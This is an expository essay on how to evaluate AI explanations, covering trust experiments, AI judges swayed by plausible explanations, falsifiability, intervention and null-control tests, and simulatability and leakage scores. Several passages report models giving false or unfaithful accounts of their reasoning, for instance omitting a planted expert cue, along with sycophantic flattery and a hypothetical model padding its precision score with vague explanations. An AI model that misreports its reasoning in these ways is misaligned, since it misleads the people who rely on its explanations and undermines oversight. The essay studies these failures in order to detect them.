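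People may notice a bad explanation more easily when they have a better one to compare it with. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, showed 99 people headlines that a model had suggested for news articles, with various kinds of justification. For some headlines, the researchers had told the model to give a false account of its reasons. People trusted these suggestions about as much as the rest when they rated them one at a time, but ranked them lower when they saw the suggestions side by side. Chatbot users normally see only one explanation. Headlines also have no single right answer, so the experiment measured trust rather than the ability to catch mistakes.

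### Arguments that readers can check

Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 80 science and engineering students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. All saw an AI's answers, six right and four wrong, and some also saw an explanation from ChatGPT-5. In the table, "recovery" means that a student rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

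| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations agreed with more of the AI's right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made students more willing to accept the AI's answers, they would have corrected fewer wrong ones. These students were also the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Each group had only 20 students, and the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery from wrong answers as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably an error. Still, a 20-point rise in recovery is large enough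 to take seriously. Even with the explanations, students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered first on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer and a third time after seeing an explanation. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the explanation did not raise it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after they saw the answer and rose to 3.81 after they saw the explanation.

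One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question line by line, but find it harder to compare a description of shapes in a grid with the picture. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, but note that they cannot isolate the cause because the experiments also used different models and explanations. The ease of checking text would also explain why Kim's participants sometimes caught Theta contradicting itself. They could see from the text that 213 million is about half of 430 million, without knowing anything about Brazil.

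### AI judges and plausible explanations

Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers, to measure how good those models are and to decide which answers to reward in training. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations mislead these judges too. Their benchmark, JUPE, keeps the answer to each question about a medical image, chart or other picture the same and varies the explanation. The main set has 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. Each of the 14 AI judges saw the picture, so it could in principle check every answer itself.

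The table shows averages across all 14 judges. The last two columns give changes relative to judging without explanations, and a negative change in c again means the judges were more willing to accept.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
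| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Generic empty text | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Trace from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plausible explanations made most judges more willing to accept answers but did not clearly help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The estimates for discriminability are consistent with a modest gain or a small loss, but they give no sign that explanations helped the average judge much. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily have missed the problem. One judge, Gemma 3-27B, became more accurate overall even though it rejected fewer of the wrong answers.

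Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, adding a plausible one led it to accept the same answer in 36% to 39% of cases. Explanations rewritten to be as persuasive as possible had no more effect than plain justifications.

Cai and colleagues also tested 70 easier questions, which the judges answered with 93% accuracy on average when asked directly. For each question, they had a model invent a wrong answer and a persuasive argument for it. The judges rejected 84% of these wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 77% when they saw one. One judge, GPT-5.4 mini, answered 98.5% of the questions correctly when asked directly, but its rejection rate also fell by 7 points. A judge that can solve a problem may not use that ability when it evaluates someone else's solution.

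The generic text was the same for every question and included claims such as "several key visual elements stand out" without naming any of them. It moved the judges slightly towards rejection, whereas a placebic reason in Langer's photocopier experiment appeared to persuade people, at least for small favours. This difference doesn't show that AI judges resist empty explanations better than people do, because the explanations were of different kinds. Placebic explanations usually restate the conclusion, as they did in the pension experiment, but the generic text in JUPE never mentioned the answer and ended by expressing only "moderate confidence". Human raters gave it about 2 out of 5 for coherence as an argument, against about 4.5 for the plausible explanations. The result suggests that text has to support the particular answer to persuade the judges, and a circular explanation might well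 meet that requirement.

The results for traces borrowed from other questions support the same conclusion. Every judge became more likely to reject answers that came with these traces, so the judges did notice whether an explanation fitted the question. But they rejected far more of both the right and the wrong answers. They seem to have judged answers by how well the explanation fitted the question, whatever the picture showed.

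Two judges behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and 63.5% to 67.7% with plausible ones. Its threshold for accepting an answer rose by about the same small amount with plausible and generic text, so it seems to have made little use of the explanations' content. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% of wrong answers without explanations and 34.4% to 39.3% with plausible ones, and its discriminability rose by 0.22 to 0.50. This gain may not have come from the content of the explanations, because discriminability also rose by 0.29 with the generic text, which contained nothing to learn. Having more text to read may have led Luna to examine the picture more carefully. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, plausible explanations did mislead Luna.

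Rejection of wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average among the eight open models, but by only 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. The researchers ran the commercial judges at the lowest reasoning level available, which may have made them easier to mislead. But asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not eliminate the drop.

### Warnings and arguments on both sides

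Two-sided explanations are an appealing remedy because they need no extra knowledge from the reader, only a second instruction to the model. The example Palod and colleagues give suggests how two-sided explanations might fall short. The model correctly gives π²/4 − 2 as the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The case for the answer contains the calculation. The case against it is a list of mistakes someone could make, with no claim that the model made any of them. One such mistake is taking the integral of x sin x from 0 to π/2 to be −1 instead of 1, which would lead to π²/4 + 2.

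Objections like these would apply equally well to any solution that used the same method, so they provide almost no information about this one. A reader who noticed that they were all hypothetical might reasonably become more confident in the answer, while a reader who didn't would just see two blocks of algebra that disagree and might become more suspicious of everything. The remedy can inform people only if the case against a wrong answer is stronger than the case against a right one, ideally because it identifies the actual error. Palod and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, but it would be worth checking before relying on the method.

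Cai and colleagues tested five short instructions for AI judges, adding one at a time. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, raising the rejection rate for wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate with explanations alone. Telling it to work out its own answer first came second, with a 13% increase. Judges still accepted more right answers than they had without explanations. Warnings that the explanation might be biased or persuasive had less effect. Results also varied a lot between models. The instruction to be conservative raised the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

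A warning can also lower acceptance without improving judgement. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how easily language models accept misinformation, measured three open models' bar for accepting a claim (c) separately from their ability to tell true claims from false ones (AUC). On LLaMA-3.1-8B, several interventions made the model more sceptical, raising c by about 0.3, but changed its AUC by less than 0.005. One of these was a message unrelated to the subject, which would have looked like a successful defence if the model had been tested only on false claims. On Gemma-2-27B, a simple warning improved the AUC by 0.061, while showing the model examples of misinformation that had been generated automatically reduced it by 0.072.

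## What must an explanation rule out to be testable?

People and AI judges often accept a convincing explanation of a wrong answer, so someone has to check explanations against what the model does. That is possible only if some behaviour would count against the explanation. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made this requirement famous, illustrated it in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) with one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Alfred Adler's psychology could explain both men's actions by saying that they felt inferior, so the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper objected that nothing anyone did could show the theory to be wrong, although Adler's followers saw this flexibility as a strength. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, predicted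 how far the sun would bend starlight, so astronomers' measurements during a 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it.

Popper held that the more outcomes a theory rules out, the more informative it is. "It will rain tomorrow" rules out a dry day. "It will rain tomorrow between two and three" also rules out a wet day with a dry afternoon, so it is more informative but more likely to be wrong. The same is true of explanations of AI systems, so a developer who wants explanations that are never wrong may end up with empty ones.

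### From prohibitions to interventions

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave a more formal account in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They treated an explanation as an argument whose premises include a general law and logically imply the thing explained. The premises must also have empirical content, meaning that an experiment or observation could test them, at least in principle. They added that a complete explanation could have served as a prediction if someone had had it before the event. For example, "The bank refuses everyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, and this applicant's debt is 50%" meets that standard.

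An argument can let us work out a fact without explaining it. Anyone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward deals with this by asking what would happen if someone intervened. Sawing a metre off the pole would shorten the shadow, but changing the shadow with a second lamp wouldn't change the pole's height. This matters for neural networks because many activations correlate with an output without helping to produce it.

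David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that testability is not enough, and that a good explanation must also be hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is testable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and a trip to Australia would refute it. But a storyteller could easily confine Demeter's grief to one hemisphere and keep the rest of the story. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to adjust, because the same geometry accounts for both the opposite seasons in the south and the long days of summer. There is no agreed way to measure how hard an explanation is to vary, but a reader can judge it roughly by asking whether the explanation, with a word or two changed, would have fitted the opposite answer just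 as well.

### What a failed prediction refutes

The main objection to strict falsifiability is that no hypothesis makes predictions by itself. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. Some kept the laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found that planet, Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory. In both cases the failed prediction showed only that something was wrong, either in the theory or in the auxiliary assumptions used to apply it.

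*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a tiny example to show how this problem arises in networks. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A researcher who thinks that A produces the output might switch A off and see no change, because B still copies X. This refutes the claim that the output *needs* A, but A may still contribute. A better test is to set A to 1 while X is 0. The output becomes 1, whereas an explanation in which B alone produces the output predicts 0.

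Another objection is that a probabilistic explanation, such as "this feature makes flattery more likely", does not rule out any particular reply, just as "this coin is fair" does not rule out 20 heads in a row.

Popper accepted both points and replied that scientists have to adopt rules about what they will count as a refutation. They may rescue a theory with a new assumption only if the assumption makes the theory more testable. For example, when astronomers assumed there was a new planet, they could work out where to point their telescopes to look for it. Scientists also have to decide how improbable a result must be before they treat it as forbidden. A fair coin gives 20 heads in a row about once in a million attempts, so most people who saw this happen would give up the claim that the coin was fair. Refutations are then provisional, but still possible as long as researchers set the rules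 before they see the results.

### Making a vague claim testable

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) applies Popper's criterion to research on neural networks, which Leavitt and Morcos thought relied too much on striking pictures and intuition. They start with a deliberately bad hypothesis, that neurons responding to particular features are "the foundation" of how networks function. Nobody could refute this because it is unclear what "foundation" rules out. The second version predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but weak, since the neurons might exist and do nothing. The third predicts that switching them off will make the network less accurate.

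The final version predicts a pattern. If the network relies on single neurons that respond to curves, then switching one off should reduce accuracy on round objects, and switching off a more selective neuron should reduce it more. If the network relies instead on combinations of neurons, switching off a combination should do more damage than switching off single neurons. A researcher who tests this version learns something from either result. Explanations do sometimes fail such tests. Leavitt and Morcos cite a network in which researchers had found a "sentiment neuron", and others later found that removing it hardly affected the network's ability to detect sentiment.

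Several position papers from 2026 suggest that the field still has this problem. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure, and that many current claims fall short. In *Position* (2026), Lin and Liu examined ten papers that make causal claims about the insides of models. None had a section stating the auxiliary assumptions that must hold for its measurements to support those claims.

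Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainable AI from three major conferences. Only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve, although 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The model agreed with a human reader on 22 of the 25 answers they checked. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44% said not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem for them.

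For example, the claim "the 'sycophantic praise' feature in Claude 3 Sonnet plays a key role in the model's flattery" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit some meaning of "key role". The table shows one way to make it testable, using invented numbers.

| Part of the claim | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Unit | The one feature that Anthropic labelled "sycophantic praise" |
| Intervention | Hold the feature at zero while the model replies to 200 users who boast about weak poems |
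| Predicted effect | The share of replies that praise the poem falls by at least 20 percentage points, while accuracy on factual questions changes by less than 2 |
| Result that would count against it | A smaller fall, a larger loss of accuracy, or an equal fall in praise when researchers switch off other features that are just as active |

Anthropic's experiment showed that turning the feature up can cause flattery. This test checks whether the model's ordinary flattery depends on that feature. The threshold of 20 points is arbitrary, but setting it in advance helps because researchers who miss a threshold they have announced cannot quietly replace their claim with a weaker one, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out.

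The test inputs must also separate an explanation from its rivals. Lee and colleagues imagine an English-to-Spanish translation system that has to choose a gender for "the doctor", and a neuron that makes it choose the masculine form. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man and every man is a doctor, "the neuron responds to doctors" and "the neuron responds to men" make the same predictions, though only the first would reveal a bias. To tell them apart, researchers need sentences about female doctors or male nurses.

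### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a well-known intervention test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

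Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable substitute for the model, with 30 million features, and traced how the features affected one another. In the trace, features for Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". There also seemed to be a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. But these findings were about the substitute, so the researchers then intervened in Claude itself. They had labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects.

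In the main test they suppressed the group of features for Texas and activated a group for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Other answers would have counted against the two-step explanation in different ways:

| Answer after the swap | What it would have suggested |
|---|---|
| Austin | The answer does not depend on the Texas features, perhaps because the shortcut is enough |
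| An unrelated word | The swap disrupts the model, but the features may not stand for states |
| Los Angeles | The new features do stand for California, but the model does not combine them with "capital" as claimed |

"Sacramento" is good evidence because the explanation predicted that specific answer out of many possible ones, and merely disturbing the model would be unlikely to produce it. Other interventions also gave results that fitted the explanation. The model named other state capitals when the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, and gave answers that were not capitals when they suppressed the features that favour saying a capital.

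The swap doesn't show whether the California features combine with "capital" or favour "Sacramento" directly. Researchers could test this by making the same swap in a prompt about the state's largest city, where the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles if the features do combine with the rest of the question. The swap shows that the route through Texas can determine the answer, but not how much the model relies on that route rather than the shortcut when nobody interferes. It also concerns only one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as selected successes. They report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

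### Explanations of a network that knows nothing

A method that produces plausible explanations of a trained network might produce equally plausible ones when there is nothing to explain. Researchers check for this with a null control, in which they run the same method on something known to lack what the explanation describes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, the heatmaps that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. They replaced a trained image classifier's learned settings with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so maps that explained what it had learned should have changed a great deal.

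The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change. Two simpler methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. With two others, the numbers changed, but the outline of a bird remained visible even after the researchers randomised several blocks. Both methods multiply their result by the picture, so the picture shows through. Some of the maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network. People may have found such maps convincing because they notice outlines themselves when they look at a picture.

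Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned what digits look like.

However, a method can fail a null control because of the pictures used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed this test. If a picture contains a single digit on a blank background, a map has little else to highlight, so maps of trained and random networks may look alike even if the method works. Adebayo's result still shows that people could not tell from the maps they were looking at whether the network had learned anything.

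### How often would a random network do as well?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns null controls into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Some brain regions seemed to respond because a standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

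To run the test, a researcher chooses a score T for how well an explanation fits and calculates it for the trained network. The researcher then randomises the network B times, applies the same method to each randomised copy and calculates:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to tell whether a film review is positive. The probe is right 80% of the time. The researcher then trains new probes on 20 randomised copies of the network, and none does better than 74%, so p = (1 + 0) ÷ 21 = 0.048, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. If two of the copies had reached 80%, p would have been 3 ÷ 21 = 0.14. The original probe would still be far better than guessing, but its accuracy would be weak evidence that the network had learned anything about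 sentiment.

The formula includes the 1 because the trained network counts as one of the 21 networks. If training made no difference, each would be equally likely to rank first, so the trained network would rank first by luck one time in 21. This means p can't fall below 0.048 with 20 copies, or below about 0.01 with 100.

The paper applies this test to BERT, an older language model, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer. This is probably because even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so the probe itself can learn which words appear in good reviews. The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT represents sentiment, although the result does not prove that BERT ignores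 it.

Null controls test different things depending on which parts of the model they randomise. In another experiment, probes estimated the location of places from activations in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers kept the model's initial representations of words and randomised only the layers that process them. The initial representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so training those layers made a difference. But a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have attributed to the layers much that was already in the initial representations.

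### What null controls can miss

How much a null control can show depends on the null it uses. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models almost never mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the process that produced the explanation still used the expert's choice.

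In one model, a direction in the activations tracked the expert's choice very closely. Altering the activations along this direction changed the words the model was likely to use in its explanation more than altering them along a comparable random direction did. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction in the same way to scrambled records of the expert's choices, and it produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore had little to do with which option the expert had chosen, which the random control alone would not have revealed. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the model's use of this information is "not established", since the model might use it in some way that the experiment did not test.

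*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) goes further and shows that a test can reject every null and still accept unsupported claims. Its first example shows why null controls are necessary. Physicists often simplify a complicated system by tracking a few quantities and expect these to predict their own future values. A description that assigns zero to every state meets this requirement perfectly, since it always correctly predicts zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only because of a numerical problem. It failed every time on a second requirement, that the description preserve other measurements chosen in advance.

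Similarity scores between networks have a related fault. One popular score compares two networks' activations as a whole and ignores any proposed matching between them, so it stayed the same when a matching was scrambled with a random rotation. A test that relied partly on this score accepted 12 of 20 false matchings. A better test changed the activations in one network, carried the change over to the other and compared the effects. It rejected all the false matchings and accepted all four genuine ones.

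The paper's last example concerns features in small language models. The researchers linked each feature to the next word that was most over-represented where the feature was active, and accepted the link if the word was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. The test rejected all 16 nulls they tried, including random directions and scrambled features.

They then removed each of the most strongly linked features from the model's activations and checked whether the model became worse at predicting the linked word in particular. This happened for 45% of the 405 features they could test, compared with 0.5% of similarly active features linked to other words. So the links carried information, but in more than half the cases, removing the feature did not have the effect that the link seemed to imply.

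Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the removal test. The researchers tried it on directions built to affect a chosen word, and it often gave the wrong result in the two setups that used the larger model. In the other two, it detected 90% of these directions, but only 40% of the features passed. The researchers also tested features by activating them in places where they were normally inactive. In this test, 65% had the predicted effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

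## How can an explanation be scored by the predictions it allows?

Replacing Texas with California tested one explanation of one answer. To score many explanations, researchers give them to someone who predicts what the model will do, and then count the correct predictions. A model is "simulatable" to the extent that people can predict its behavior this way.

### From forward simulation to altered inputs

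Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tests of this kind in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and works out what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

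Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, altered the inputs and asked people to predict the model's new output. Such predictions are easier to score than changes people suggest themselves. Counterfactual simulation now usually means this kind of test, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026).

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with 32 students, who predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews (positive or negative) and people's incomes (above or below $50,000). They tested the students on inputs other than the explained ones, so that the explanations couldn't contain the answers, and measured accuracy before and after the students saw explanations. They chose cases so that the networks were wrong half the time, so students couldn't do well just by working out the right answer. They also required a prediction for every input, even when the explanation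 didn't help.

Few explanations clearly helped. LIME, a method that lists the words or facts that counted most for or against an output, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data (p = 0.014). A method that pointed to a similar known case raised it by 10 points on altered inputs (p = 0.032). The other 18 comparisons showed no significant effect, and with 20 comparisons we would expect about one to look significant by chance. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict accuracy well either. A rating one point higher (out of 7) was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 percentage points.

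The protocol that Mayne and colleagues use for self-explanations has five steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose an altered version of the input.
3. A predictor, who can be a person or another AI model, sees the original input, the model's answer and the altered input, and predicts the model's new answer.
4. The predictor sees the same material plus the explanation, and predicts again.
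5. The model answers the altered input, and the researchers compare both predictions with its real answer.

The predictor's job is to match the model's output, even when that output is wrong. If the bank's model would unfairly refuse an application, "refuse" is the correct prediction.

### Generality and precision

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the third step and looks only at what readers would infer from the explanation. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that "all birds can fly". Readers would expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" as well. If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled readers about how it would answer.

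Precision is the share of such expectations that turn out to be correct:

precision = questions where the expected answer matches the model's ÷ questions where the explanation implies any answer

Generality measures how varied those questions are. It is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of them. "Humans do not consume meat" has implications for more varied questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general.

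To measure both, Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions to suit each explanation. Human judges (or GPT-4, for one of the two tasks) then decided which answer, if any, followed from the explanation, using common sense to fill gaps. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks. "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't imply anything about whether pigs can use chopsticks, so the researchers would discard that question.

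A sensible explanation can still mislead. In one example, GPT-4 said a BLT, a bacon sandwich, was hard to get in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. Readers would expect it to say the same of pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find. On general-knowledge questions like this one, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 83%, compared with 92% for people who wrote explanations and then answered new questions themselves.

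Chen and colleagues found that more plausible explanations were not more precise. For each question, they compared four explanations that people had rated for factual correctness and coherence. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.01, although the raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.39). The study could have missed a modest relationship, because each precision score rested on only about five or six questions. An explanation with a true precision of 80% could easily have scored 67% or 100%. Still, the result does not support using plausibility ratings in place of a test of predictions.

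Precision has a serious weakness as a test for emptiness. The bank's sentence "the overall profile did not meet our standards" implies no particular decision on any altered application, so Chen's method would discard every question. The sentence's precision would be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined, and it would be left out of the average.

A model could raise its average this way. Suppose it explains ten decisions, five with a precision of 90% and five with 60%, for an average of 75%. If it replaced the five weaker explanations with the sentence about the overall profile, its average would rise to 90%, but its readers would know less. Generality would not reliably reveal this, because it measures how varied the remaining questions are, not how many remain. Researchers who report precision should also report how often the explanations implied any answer. In Chen's study, they did so 59% of the time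 for general-knowledge questions.

Explanations that are too narrow can avoid a penalty in the same way. One of Hase and Bansal's film reviews began "A bittersweet film", and a method called Anchor explained its positive classification with the word "bittersweet". The altered review began "A teary film", so the explanation no longer applied. A precision score would exclude that case, but people in the experiment still had to make a prediction, so an explanation that didn't help them could not improve their score.

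### Simulatability gain

Even a high precision does not show that an explanation helped, because readers might have predicted the same answers without it. The remedy is to subtract the predictor's accuracy without the explanation:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

Mayne and colleagues then divide this by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

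A normalised gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct. Zero means no overall benefit, and a negative score means predictions got worse.

Suppose the bank's model has refused an application, and a predictor has to guess its decisions on ten altered versions. In five of them the debt is below 40% of income. The model approves four of these and refuses the fifth, in which the applicant has also lost their job. The other five change the address or the job but leave the debt too high, and the model refuses them all.

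Without an explanation, the predictor guesses that the model will refuse every time and is right in six of the ten cases. The sentence about the overall profile gives no reason to change any of those guesses. The explanation "debt exceeds 40% of income" leads the predictor to expect approval in the five cases with lower debt, and nine of the ten predictions are then correct.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Precision | Gain | Normalised gain |
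|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | | | |
| "The overall profile did not meet our standards" | 6 of 10 | undefined | 0 | 0 ÷ 0.4 = 0 |
| "Debt exceeds 40% of income" | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.3 | 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 |

The vague explanation now gets the score it deserves. The specific one reduced the number of errors by three quarters, from four to one.

Ten applications would be too few for a real test. The specific explanation improved four predictions and worsened one, and five coin flips would do at least that well 19% of the time. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 altered inputs.

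Normalising makes it easier to compare predictors who start from different levels. Going from 90% to 95% removes half the errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth. But normalising also magnifies noise when the starting accuracy is high. If the predictor had got nine of the ten applications right without an explanation, getting one more right with it would give a normalised gain of 1, and getting one fewer right would give −1.

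A score of 1 may also be impossible, because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues asked two models each question repeatedly and calculated how well someone could score by always predicting the model's most common answer to that question. The highest possible normalised gain was 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.78 for Qwen3-32B.

### Explanations that give away the answer

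Many earlier studies of written explanations tested predictors on the same question the explanation was about. This allows leakage, in which the text reveals the answer without giving a reason for it. For example, anyone could predict a refusal after reading "We refused this application because it did not qualify."

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human-written explanations gave away the answer for about 85% of common-sense questions and 97% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. They do not count this as a fault in itself, since a good reason usually points to the answer, as "debt exceeds 40% of income" points to a refusal.

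Their solution was to have a predictor guess the answer from the explanation alone. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. They calculate the simulatability gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give the two groups equal weight:

leakage-adjusted score = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 explanations leak and have a gain of 0.30, while ten do not leak and have a gain of −0.10. The ordinary gain is 0.26, but the adjusted score is 0.10.

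The adjustment can make a big difference. With one model's explanations, the predictor was right 94% of the time about whether one sentence followed from another, but the adjusted score was −16 points because the explanations that did not leak the answer tended to mislead the predictor. When Hase and colleagues had people rate explanations from 1 to 5, those that leaked the answer got higher ratings, but the ratings did not track the adjusted score.

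A restatement can still do well on this score, because it keeps its unfair advantage within the leaking group. Chen, Brahman and colleagues designed REV to deal with restatements directly. They first combine the question and answer into a vacuous statement, such as the one about keeping mushrooms in the refrigerator. They train one model to recover the answer from that statement alone, and another to recover it from the statement together with the explanation. The score is the difference in the logarithm of the probability that each assigns to the answer:

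REV = ln(probability with statement and explanation) − ln(probability with statement alone)

If the explanation raised the probability of "refrigerator" from 50% to 80%, for example, the score would be ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.47. A score of zero means the explanation added nothing to the restatement, and a negative score means it did not support the answer.

The vacuous statement already contains the answer, so a model can be almost certain of it before reading the explanation, and a good explanation can then add little. *RORA* tested the scores on true-or-false questions, including one about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation for that question was a list of facts: Chuck Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The table shows average scores for this kind of explanation and for several variations. The scales differ, so scores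 can only be compared within a column.

| Text | Leakage-adjusted score | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts plus the bare answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The bare answer ("The answer is True") | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The leakage-adjusted score ranked restatements above real facts, and it was undefined when every explanation leaked because there was no non-leaking group to average. REV scored the bare answer highest, though it should have penalized such text.

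RORA did better by training its predictor to ignore the leak. A small model finds the words that reveal the answer, and another rewrites them to fit each possible answer. The predictor then trains on all the versions, so it learns not to rely on those words. Adding the bare answer to the facts barely changed the RORA score, and the two empty texts scored much lower than the facts.

None of the three scores measures whether an explanation contains anything true about the model. REV and RORA measure how well a text supports an answer, so a good textbook could score highly on both. REV can also give a high score to text that supports a wrong answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues found similar average REV scores for the reasoning of GPT-3 (0.92) and Google's LaMDA (0.99), even though GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%.

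Altering the inputs is a simpler solution to leakage. In the five-step protocol, the predictor knows the original answer before reading the explanation, so restating that answer gives it no new information.

### Choosing the altered inputs

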